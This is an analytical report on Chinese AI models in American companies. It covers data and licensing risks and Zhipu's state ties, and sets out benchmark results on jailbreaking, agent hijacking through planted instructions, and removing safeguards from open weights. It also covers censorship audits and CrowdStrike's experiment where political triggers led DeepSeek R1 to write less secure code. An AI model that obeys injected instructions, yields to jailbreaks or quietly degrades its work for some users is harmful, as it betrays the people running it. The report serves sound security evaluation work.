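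Support cases can contain names, addresses and complaints about strangers' behaviour, so where the model runs matters a great deal at this scale. A model's weights can't send data to China by themselves. Other software handles the model's input and output, and Airbnb and its American provider control the software that Airbnb uses. Alibaba never receives the guest's complaint, so Chinese intelligence can't get it by demanding it from Alibaba. According to IANS, the committees themselves accept that American hosting makes a direct transfer of users' data to China much less likely.

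Data can still leak if the American provider is careless. A downloaded package may also include code as well as weights, and engineers need to check that code before they run it. Agent hijacking could expose a customer's details too, but that can happen with a model from any country, and the company can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do.

DoorDash uses Chinese models more broadly. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That threshold is low for a company of DoorDash's size, so the count shows that its engineers readily use Chinese models, but not that its business depends on all of them.

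Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. This weakens the idea that their use of Chinese models directly finances Chinese AI companies. It also makes that use hard to track, since an investigator looking for payments to Alibaba would find none.

Anysphere built Composer 2, its main in-house model for the coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a bank that had banned Chinese models could have been using one through Cursor without knowing it. The bill of materials that the House committees propose would show customers which base model a product uses.

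Local hosting doesn't remove dependence on the developer either. A company that hosts an Alibaba model and later wants a better one must wait for Alibaba to release it or switch to another supplier. DoorDash, for example, estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

Licences can also change. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Alibaba did the same with its next Qwen model, Airbnb might have to pay more, change models or keep using its ageing copy. This is a business risk, but it would not give Alibaba access to guests' data.

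### Zhipu's ties to the Chinese state

The Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine related companies on the Entity List on 16 January 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) says the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through advanced AI research. By default, officials refuse licences to supply them.

The rules require "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" before the government lists a company. That is a much lower standard than proof in court, and the notice gives none of the facts about Zhipu. The listing committee, with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Zhipu can therefore stay on the list without officials finding anything new.

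Zhipu replied that the decision "lacks factual basis" and would not materially affect its business, because it had its own core technology. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* prints the full statement, which doesn't mention the military. Eight months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu had become the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI developers. The Commerce Department was trying to keep American technology from a company it believed was helping the Chinese military. It made no finding about whether Zhipu's models were safe to use.

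The Bloomberg story that describes the ledger also reports that four of Zhipu's founders worked between 2018 and 2021 on a research project co-funded by the China General Technology Research Institute. In September 2026, Britain's MI5 said that this institute has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security. The project had a budget of 2.94 million yuan (around $400,000) and aimed to analyse social media posts and map people's connections. One goal was to build a knowledge base of "China-related key persons".

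The founders' role is well documented, because the source is the researchers' own 78-page report. It is unclear whether the founders knew of the institute's alleged ties to the ministry, and MI5's alert did not mention Zhipu. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called MI5's allegations baseless. Bloomberg notes that In-Q-Tel, an investment firm set up by the CIA, has invested in American AI start-ups. The founders' history is a reason to distrust Zhipu with sensitive data, but a company can't use it to determine whether the weights of a GLM model contain anything harmful.

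OpenAI has said that Zhipu received more than $1.4 billion in state investment (Lamba, 2025, *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*). OpenAI is a rival and courts foreign governments with its own programme, so the exact sum deserves some caution. There is little doubt that the state has invested, since Bloomberg has separately reported backing from local governments, as well as from Alibaba and Tencent.

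Public money also supports Chinese AI developers other than Zhipu. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups and a national network to pool computing power, but attributes most of the industry's growth to private technology firms. Public money helps explain low prices, which supports the committees' argument about dependence. It adds little to the argument about data, because the intelligence law applies to a Chinese developer whether or not the state owns shares in it.

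### What military use of a model shows about its developer

In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen tenders mentioning DeepSeek from organisations affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, according to Taiwan News. The military projects Reuters described included packs of robot dogs and swarms of drones that track targets by themselves. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* adds that Chinese police are exploring DeepSeek for surveillance and for writing reports. It also describes a debate inside the PLA, where some institutions doubt that the model is very useful.

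*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes more recent military requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The House committees cite a July 2026 tender that required bidders for a PLA cyber training facility to integrate DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers.

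The documents are good evidence that the Chinese military wants these models, but weaker evidence of what it has. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, and neither DeepSeek nor the defence ministry answered its questions (Taipei Times, 2025). The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) notes that even for signed contracts, procurement records name the winning bidder but don't show whether anything arrived.

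They are even weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own conduct. Anyone can download its weights, so a contractor could win a tender and install the model without ever contacting the company. According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, the Chinese military very likely also uses models from Meta and OpenAI, but few people would conclude that Meta serves the Chinese military. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's named Chinese partners had won bids to supply organisations on the Entity List for their military ties. Nvidia replied that companies in its partner network don't necessarily receive its products.

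Evidence that DeepSeek had directly helped the PLA would be much more significant, such as a contract with a unit, engineers sent to adapt the model for a weapon, or early access to an unreleased version. Such help would strengthen the case for denying DeepSeek American chips. It would not by itself make a downloaded copy of the model riskier for Airbnb, since American developers also work for their own country's military.

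The project that called for models from four developers specified a network cut off from the internet. So the Chinese military would run the models on machines the developers can't reach, for much the same reason a careful American company would.

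## Benchmark tests: how well Chinese models resist misuse and manipulation

A model on an isolated machine can't send data to its developer, but someone can still jailbreak it or hijack an agent built on it. Testers measure both weaknesses by giving several models the same set of tasks, called a benchmark, and comparing their scores. DeepSeek's models have done badly on most of these tests. Some other Chinese models have done much better, and some American ones have done just as badly.

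### Early claims about DeepSeek R1

Cisco, the American network-equipment company, tested R1 in January 2025. Its researchers drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection, and applied an automated jailbreak. R1 blocked none of them. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, blocked two (4 percent), a difference from R1 that could easily be chance. OpenAI's o1-preview blocked about three quarters. So even this early test gave little reason to think the weakness was specific to Chinese models.

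The following month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview that a DeepSeek model had done worse on a bioweapons test than basically any other model his company had tested. The test measured whether a model would give out information that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He added that he did not think such models were dangerous in this way yet, though they might soon be.

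Anthropic did not publish the test, so outsiders can't tell how many questions it contained, which DeepSeek model was tested, whether the answers were correct, or how American open-weight models scored. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, since they could help someone build a weapon, but a company can still publish the number of questions and each model's score. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek. A remark like this is a good reason for a government laboratory to run its own test, but it can't support a ranking of countries or a ban.

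### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation, which NIST published on 30 September 2025, was much larger. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (the May update to R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

CAISI tested for agent hijacking by exposing agents built on each model to malicious instructions in a simulated environment and measuring how often the agents followed them. Some hijacked agents downloaded and ran malware. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed the malicious instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models did on average.

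That ratio doesn't show how often an agent fails. R1-0528 would have obeyed 12 percent of the time if the American models obeyed 1 percent of the time, and 60 percent if they obeyed 5 percent. A company might accept a 12 percent rate for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but no sensible company would accept 60 percent for one that can spend money.

In the simpler jailbreak test, the staff sent each model openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique and counted how many it answered. R1-0528 answered 94 percent, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. For requests on topics such as phishing and malware, TechRepublic reports ranges of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models. Those figures presumably come from a different breakdown of the results, but the gap is just as wide.

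A difference of 86 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The models' ages don't explain it either, because R1-0528 came out in the same month as Opus 4. CAISI also used DeepSeek's best result for both headline figures, which, if anything, favours DeepSeek. The evaluation is strong evidence that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse and manipulate than the American models in the test.

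### Which American models CAISI chose

The weak point of CAISI's tests is the choice of American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes that three came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI tested nothing from Google, Meta or xAI, and only gpt-oss had open weights. The hijacking figure may not include gpt-oss, since NIST compares DeepSeek with American "frontier" models for hijacking but uses the broader term "reference models" for jailbreaks.

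Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece. He asks why it left out Llama and models from the French company Mistral, and argues that including them would have shown that the weakness is common to open models. He also objects that nobody can reproduce results from private benchmarks, and thinks DeepSeek simply spent less on safety training. Hartford makes models without safeguards, so he has a stake in the argument too.

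Hartford is right about Llama and Mistral, but he overstates his case. CAISI did include one open-weight American model, gpt-oss, which probably did fairly well. If the 8 percent is a plain average of all four American models, gpt-oss can't have answered more than 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Hartford says gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak but gives no measurements. His complaint about private benchmarks is only partly fair, because keeping the questions secret also stops developers from training on them.

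A Chinese test from around the same time provides several of the missing comparisons. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave 96 jailbreak queries to a wide range of models. An automated grader scored whether each model refused and how specific and convincing any help it gave was.

Attacks on DeepSeek's models succeeded at rates from 25.0 percent, for V3.1 in its reasoning mode, to 66.7 percent, for the older V3-0324. None succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 or gpt-oss, and only 2 of the 96 queries (2.1 percent) succeeded against Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, another American open-weight model. These results agree with CAISI's. But the success rate was 30.2 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and against its Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 33.3 percent with reasoning and 75.0 percent without. xAI's Grok-3-mini had the highest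 rate, at 76.0 percent.

With 96 queries, a rate near 30 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The results therefore can't separate DeepSeek V3.1 without reasoning, at 34.4 percent, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both are clearly worse than Claude. If CAISI had included models from Google and xAI, it would probably still have found DeepSeek weak, but it could hardly have described the result as a gap between Chinese and American models.

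The FlagEval team also sent 120 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The DeepSeek versions failed on 26.7 to 30.8 percent of them, Claude Sonnet 4 in its reasoning mode on 5.8 percent, and Grok-3-mini on 50.0 percent. Twenty of the requests concerned chemical and biological weapons or drugs. DeepSeek failed on 40 to 50 percent of those and Claude on none, which fits Amodei's account. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning failed on 60 percent, and Grok-3-mini on 85 percent. With only 20 requests, each one changes the rate by 5 points, so the exact order is not very reliable.

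### Differences within one developer and between countries

If Chinese origin caused weak safeguards, models from the same Chinese developer should perform similarly on safety tests, and Chinese models as a group should do clearly worse than American ones. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) allows a rough check of both predictions. Tong, Zhao and colleagues, who work mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested 18 models on requests about privacy, crime, misinformation, physical and psychological harm, hate, and sexual content.

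Jailbreak attempts succeeded 9.6 percent of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3 percent of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long chains of reasoning. The reported rates differ by increments consistent with 50 requests in each of the six categories, each tried with five jailbreak methods. That would mean 1,500 attempts per model, with about 144 successes against V3.2 and 680 against Speciale.

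Both models come from the same company in the same city and are subject to the same laws, so nationality can't explain the difference between them. Speciale was also worse when the testers used no jailbreak, answering 11.7 percent of the harmful requests compared with 0.3 percent for V3.2. Tong and colleagues suggest that training a model hard for reasoning can weaken its safeguards, but their comparison can't prove that, since the two versions may differ in other ways.

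The same thing happens at other companies. The table gives the highest and lowest jailbreak rates in *ForesightSafety Bench* for each developer with at least two models in the test.

| Developer | Country | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 45.3% (V3.2-Speciale) | 9.6% (V3.2) | 35.7 |
| Google | US | 33.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 1.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 31.3 |
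| Meta | US | 30.5% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 4.3% (Llama 3.3) | 26.1 |
| Moonshot | China | 18.0% (Kimi K2) | 0.7% (Kimi K2.5) | 17.3 |
| Alibaba | China | 11.1% (Qwen3-max) | 4.7% (Qwen2.5) | 6.4 |
| Anthropic | US | 1.9% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.9 |
| ByteDance | China | 4.6% (Doubao 1.8) | 3.9% (Doubao 1.6) | 0.7 |

The ten Chinese models average 10.9 percent and the eight American models 9.4 percent. This 1.5-point difference is much smaller than the 35.7-point difference between two versions of one DeepSeek model. Country accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance in these 18 rates.

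The averages depend heavily on a few models that did badly. Without Speciale, the Chinese average falls to 7.1 percent, below the American average. The medians, which are less sensitive to extremes, still show some American advantage, at 6.7 percent for China and 2.7 percent for the United States. This is mostly because Anthropic supplied three of the eight American models, and all three did very well. OpenAI's models are missing from this part of the test, and including them would probably have widened the gap.

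The Beijing institute gave its worst score to DeepSeek and its best to Anthropic, which is some evidence against the reasonable suspicion that it favours Chinese models.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 improved on Kimi K2 and, in this test, yielded less often than either of Google's Gemini 3 models. A rule that bans all Chinese models because of DeepSeek's results would also ban K2.5. Meta's Llama 4, by contrast, did far worse than the older Llama 3.3. A buyer therefore needs a result for the exact version, and can't rely on the developer's reputation or assume that newer models are safer.

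### Why the rates for DeepSeek differ so much

Jailbreaks work on DeepSeek models 9.6 percent of the time or nearly always, depending on the test. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts, using requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A public jailbreak made for the previous model worked on V4-Pro unchanged.

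These results may be compatible. Suppose a model resists four jailbreaks completely and always fails against the fifth. A tester who averages across all five would report an attack success rate of 20 percent, and one who uses only the best jailbreak would report 100 percent. The average measures how well the model resists a mix of attacks, while the rate for the best attack is closer to what a determined criminal would achieve, because the criminal would keep using the one that works.

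The type of attack also affects how companies' models compare, so a tester could make DeepSeek look better or worse by choosing different attacks. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried seven attack methods on 510 harmful behaviours. DeepSeek partly withstood some automated attacks but was more vulnerable to prompts written by hand. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent.

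Testers also access the models in different ways. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. The FlagEval team tested most models through the companies' own services, but used both DeepSeek's service and outside hosts for DeepSeek. A hosted model may have filters that the weights alone lack. For these reasons, the results are mainly useful for comparing models within a single test.

### CAISI's mixed results for GLM-5.2

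CAISI published few safeguard results in the months after its first DeepSeek report. When it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it measured capability and political censorship. CAISI (2026) reported only capability and cost in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, CAISI (2026) evaluated safeguards again and called the performance of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on safeguards and security "mixed".

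None of the hijacking attacks in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) succeeded against GLM-5.2. The agent worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI staff tried 31 publicly known attacks, with four malicious tasks and three places to plant the instructions. For each model, they found the strongest attack for each combination of task and place, then tested that attack on fresh cases.

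That zero calls for some caution, because developers can train a model to resist publicly known attacks. CAISI had found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old attacks well, but new attacks designed for it succeeded far more often. It therefore also used an automated system that creates attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test was much narrower, covering only one malicious task and one place to plant it, with five runs.

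The results on misuse were less consistent. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as help with sabotage or with evading cybersecurity defences. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that had no openly malicious wording and involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

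Those ten tasks are harder to judge than they sound, because defenders also build such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is. A model that refused all of them would be of little use to a security team. But an attacker can describe the work in the same neutral words, so GLM-5.2's refusals would mainly stop attackers who say openly what they are doing.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. A fluent but wrong answer could therefore count against a model's safeguards without helping anyone make a weapon.

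CAISI tested the American models (Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and GPT-5.5) with system-level safeguards switched on, including separate filters if the developer used them. It ran the Chinese models without any such filters. This fairly reflects what people get, since an Anthropic customer gets the filters and someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets only the model. But it is a poor test of whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully.

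A hospital that runs GLM-5.2 could add its own filter, as Hartford advises for any model. CAISI could easily test GLM-5.2 with an added filter, or an American open-weight model without one, to separate the effect of the filters from that of the training.

### How much open weights explain

In *ForesightSafety Bench*, the nine open-weight models average 13.8 percent and the nine closed ones 6.7 percent. This gap of about 7 points is nearly five times the gap between the countries. The FlagEval team likewise concluded that open-weight reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable. Since the leading Chinese developers release so many of their models openly, comparing Chinese models with American ones often largely means comparing open models with closed ones.

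Openness doesn't fully explain the differences between models. In the FlagEval test, the open models gpt-oss and Phi-4-reasoning-plus almost never gave way, while the closed models Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (with its reasoning switched off) gave way about three quarters of the time. Some open models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, also did well in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Developers can clearly train an open-weight model to resist jailbreaks if they make enough effort, and DeepSeek apparently hasn't.

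Such training has limited value against deliberate misuse, though, once the weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it. A skilled criminal could also remove the safeguards from gpt-oss. Good refusals in an open-weight model will stop an impulsive teenager and may slow down a fraudster unwilling to put in much effort, but they won't stop a competent group with its own servers.

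This weakens the use of jailbreak rates as an argument for banning Chinese models. An American insurer's staff are unlikely to jailbreak the company's model to build a weapon, and a ban wouldn't stop criminals abroad from using them. The rates matter more for companies that host models for the public, because these companies can add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. A rule requiring them to do this would be as useful for Llama 4 as for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

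### Hijacking tests across more companies

Agent hijacking is a much more direct risk to American companies, since the victim is whoever runs the agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the best comparison, a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. CAISI and UK AISI took part in the research alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer.

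Attackers hijacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5 percent of attempts, the lowest rate of any model tested. They succeeded in 4.8 percent of attempts against Kimi K2 and 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest rate. The two American models therefore differed by a factor of 17, more than the factor of 12 in CAISI's DeepSeek report.

The rates aren't fully comparable. Kimi K2 can't read images, so it wasn't tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen, which were Gemini's worst. Without them Gemini would still come last, but by much less. The attackers could also see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually would, so all the rates are higher than a company should expect. But even a 0.5 percent rate is worrying in an agent that reads thousands of emails a day.

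The researchers then replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model. Of these, 53 percent worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51 percent on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was vulnerable to 45 percent, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, to only 16 percent. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to its robustness than its capability does. Open-weight models, including one from Meta, were generally less robust.

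CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once and that the models differed sharply. It also repeats CAISI's earlier finding that DeepSeek was more vulnerable than leading American models, but doesn't mention that the model with the highest failure rate came from Google. A reader who saw only this summary could easily conclude that hijacking is mainly a problem with Chinese models.

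The hijacking evidence supports a rule that companies must test an agent before they let it handle money or private data. Such a rule would probably have kept DeepSeek's 2025 models out of sensitive work. The tests would also have flagged Nova 1 Premier, which a ban on Chinese models would not cover. Companies would have to test the version they run, because further training can make a model easier or harder to hijack. Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Qwen, so a published score for the original model is only a starting point.

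## Experiments on political slant and hidden behaviour

Critics of Chinese models also fear faults that come from the developer's training and, unlike agent hijacking, need no attacker. A user might get propaganda in reply to an ordinary question, insecure code because the prompt mentioned Tibet, or sabotage when a secret trigger appears. Researchers have demonstrated the propaganda many times. The main evidence for the insecure code is one large experiment with important gaps, and the case for sabotage is mostly that nobody can rule it out.

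### Censorship and political slant

In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did, NIST reports.

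That ratio does not show the underlying rates. TechRepublic reports rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, so the slant was only occasional. The ratio also implies that the American models repeated some of the party's claims.

In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking from a larger set of questions. On average, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

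A talking-point score can miss an answer that avoids the subject. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 for such answers. The researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China, and asked R1 to comment on each in Chinese through DeepSeek's API. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could check whether key words in the reasoning were missing from the answer.

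For 12 topics (1.9 percent), the API returned an error or a blank. For another 72 (11.1 percent), R1 reasoned about the topic and then gave an answer containing none of the prompt's key words. Most of these topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. Questions about technology and the environment produced no censorship of either sort.

The audit is good evidence that R1 suppresses some subjects, but it measures the extent only roughly, since an answer can discuss a protest without repeating the prompt's words. The audit found no censorship on the 20 comparison topics, which included Florida Man and the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. But even if the true rate were 11 percent, a sample of 20 would include no censored topics about one time in ten. Qiu and colleagues also treat words such as "innovation" and "enhance" as possible signs of propaganda because they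 are common in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, although these words are also common in corporate brochures.

Qiu and colleagues tested only DeepSeek. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, compared models from China with models from elsewhere. Pan and Xu put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models, according to CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the time and the Western ones 0 to 3 percent. By contrast, the jailbreak rates of Chinese and American models overlap heavily.

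Chinese developers censor their models in different ways. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read four models' Chinese answers to 32 sensitive questions. Alibaba's Qwen used propaganda framing in 94 percent of its answers and DeepSeek in 78 percent. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 questions accurately and in detail in English, including provocative ones about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. In Chinese, it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong.

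These percentages are much higher than CAISI's partly because they measure something different. If a model's answer agrees with two of the ten talking points attached to a question, CAISI would score the answer at 20 percent, while a reviewer looking for propaganda framing might count the whole answer as an instance of it.

Small tests of censorship, such as a journalist reporting a chatbot's single reply about Tiananmen, can also be very misleading. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* initially found a gap of 88 percentage points between how Kimi K2 treated CCP-sensitive questions and how it treated others, based on 8 questions. The gap fell to 9 points with 32 questions. For DeepSeek V3-0324, it fell from 75 points to slightly below zero.

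### Whether the slant is in the weights or in a filter

Chinese developers appear to train censorship into the weights and also to filter their hosted services.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often models comply with requests involving political claims. Some of the claims criticise China and appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for requests involving these claims than for harmless requests. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts. Even if K3 would have complied with all 55, the filter would explain only 28 of the 64 points, so most of the difference probably comes from the model itself.

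DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest drop in compliance of the 19 models tested, from 96 percent for harmless claims to 18 percent for China-critical ones. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical claims (83 percent) than with the harmless ones (70 percent). A test that counted every refusal as good safety behaviour would therefore score DeepSeek higher for censorship.

The best evidence that the weights contain the slant comes from tests without a filter. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security firm CrowdStrike ran R1's raw weights itself. The model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. It often planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help.

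Researchers have also found signs of the slant inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal activity of different models and identifies a "feature" (a recurring pattern in that activity) linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. This also suggests that the censorship comes from training.

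*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to measure how far a model's answers differed from those of mostly Western models. R1's answers consistently differed, but those from the copy hosted by Amazon Web Services did not.

CrowdStrike's result is stronger evidence because the model it tested had no filter that could explain the refusals. A host can change a model's answers by using different instructions or settings, which may explain the Amazon copy's results. A company should test the copy it plans to use in every language its customers speak. On 100 questions about American politics, neither copy of R1 differed significantly from the Western models, so R1's slant appears to be specific to China.

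### How far Chinese origin explains the slant

A model's country of origin explains its political slant better than it explains weak safeguards. Chinese law requires the slant, and developers must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. CEIAS counted 611 registered services by November 2025. French and American developers face no such rule unless they launch in China.

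Chinese censorship may affect models made elsewhere, because they learn from Chinese text. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature* examined Chinese media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents. Fortune notes that the evidence doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it evaluated, and warns that such models could expose Chinese speakers abroad to information control designed for people in China.

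The slant may also affect subjects that aren't obviously political. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares how DeepSeek and four Western models rated the moral acceptability of conduct in a range of scenarios. DeepSeek differed most from the Western models on Mandarin scenarios about institutions, some of which touched on corruption and governance. The effect was modest. If you drew one DeepSeek rating and one Western rating at random, DeepSeek's would differ from the Western one in the same direction about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no overall difference.

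Political slant matters a great deal in a history tutor for schools or a service that summarises news about Taiwan, but hardly at all in software that sorts refund requests. A school district could reasonably refuse to buy a history tutor built on Qwen because of evidence of slant, but that evidence gives little support to a ban that also covers the refund software.

### CrowdStrike's experiment on DeepSeek's code

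That reasoning assumes that political training affects only political answers. CrowdStrike tested this by giving R1 ordinary programming tasks and adding unrelated, politically sensitive details.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Their basic instruction told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, including the basic one, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code for security. It spotted vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy on 85 samples that a person had also graded.

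R1 produced vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added details, close to the 16 percent Lawfare reports for a Western open-source model. When the researchers told R1 that it was writing for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. References to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and to Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code.

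CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as a relative increase of almost 50 percent. The share of insecure programs rose by about 8 percentage points, or roughly 20 more programs out of 250.

A difference of that size could be chance. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, random variation would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike compared 120 altered instructions with the basic one, so three or four such gaps would be unsurprising even if the added details had no effect. CrowdStrike says several of the details made a statistically significant difference, and chance is a less likely explanation if most of those were politically sensitive. But its post doesn't include the full set of rates or describe any correction for making so many comparisons.

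The Tibet example also adds both an industrial control system and a location to the prompt. CrowdStrike lists industrial control systems and the United States among its modifiers, but its post gives no rate for an industrial control system outside Tibet. If R1 wrote insecure code 25 percent of the time for an industrial control system in Ohio, the mention of Tibet would explain very little of the result.

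In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up page and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. In 35 percent of the versions, the site stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club produced much less serious flaws, but CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it repeated either request.

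CrowdStrike also tested several Western models but doesn't report their vulnerability rates with the politically sensitive terms, the comparison that would matter most for a restriction based on origin. American models might also write worse code in some contexts, such as for a group they have learned to associate with danger. The modifiers included "run by the Islamic State", so CrowdStrike probably has some of the data needed to check. An independent team could also repeat the experiment, since R1's weights are public.

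The refusals are a clearer difference, because Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong. But an American company with a Falun Gong customer would notice a refusal, whereas it might use insecure code without realising it was insecure.

CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to establish why the quality varied, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave one way has unintended bad effects on its other behaviour. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something negative, which may then have lowered the quality of its code. A simpler possibility is that R1 uses part of its reasoning on whether to help at all, leaving less for the program.

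The researchers found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Llama is American, so if the effects are real, they probably came from DeepSeek's training and can be passed to models built on American ones. A rule meant to prevent them would have to cover such models too.

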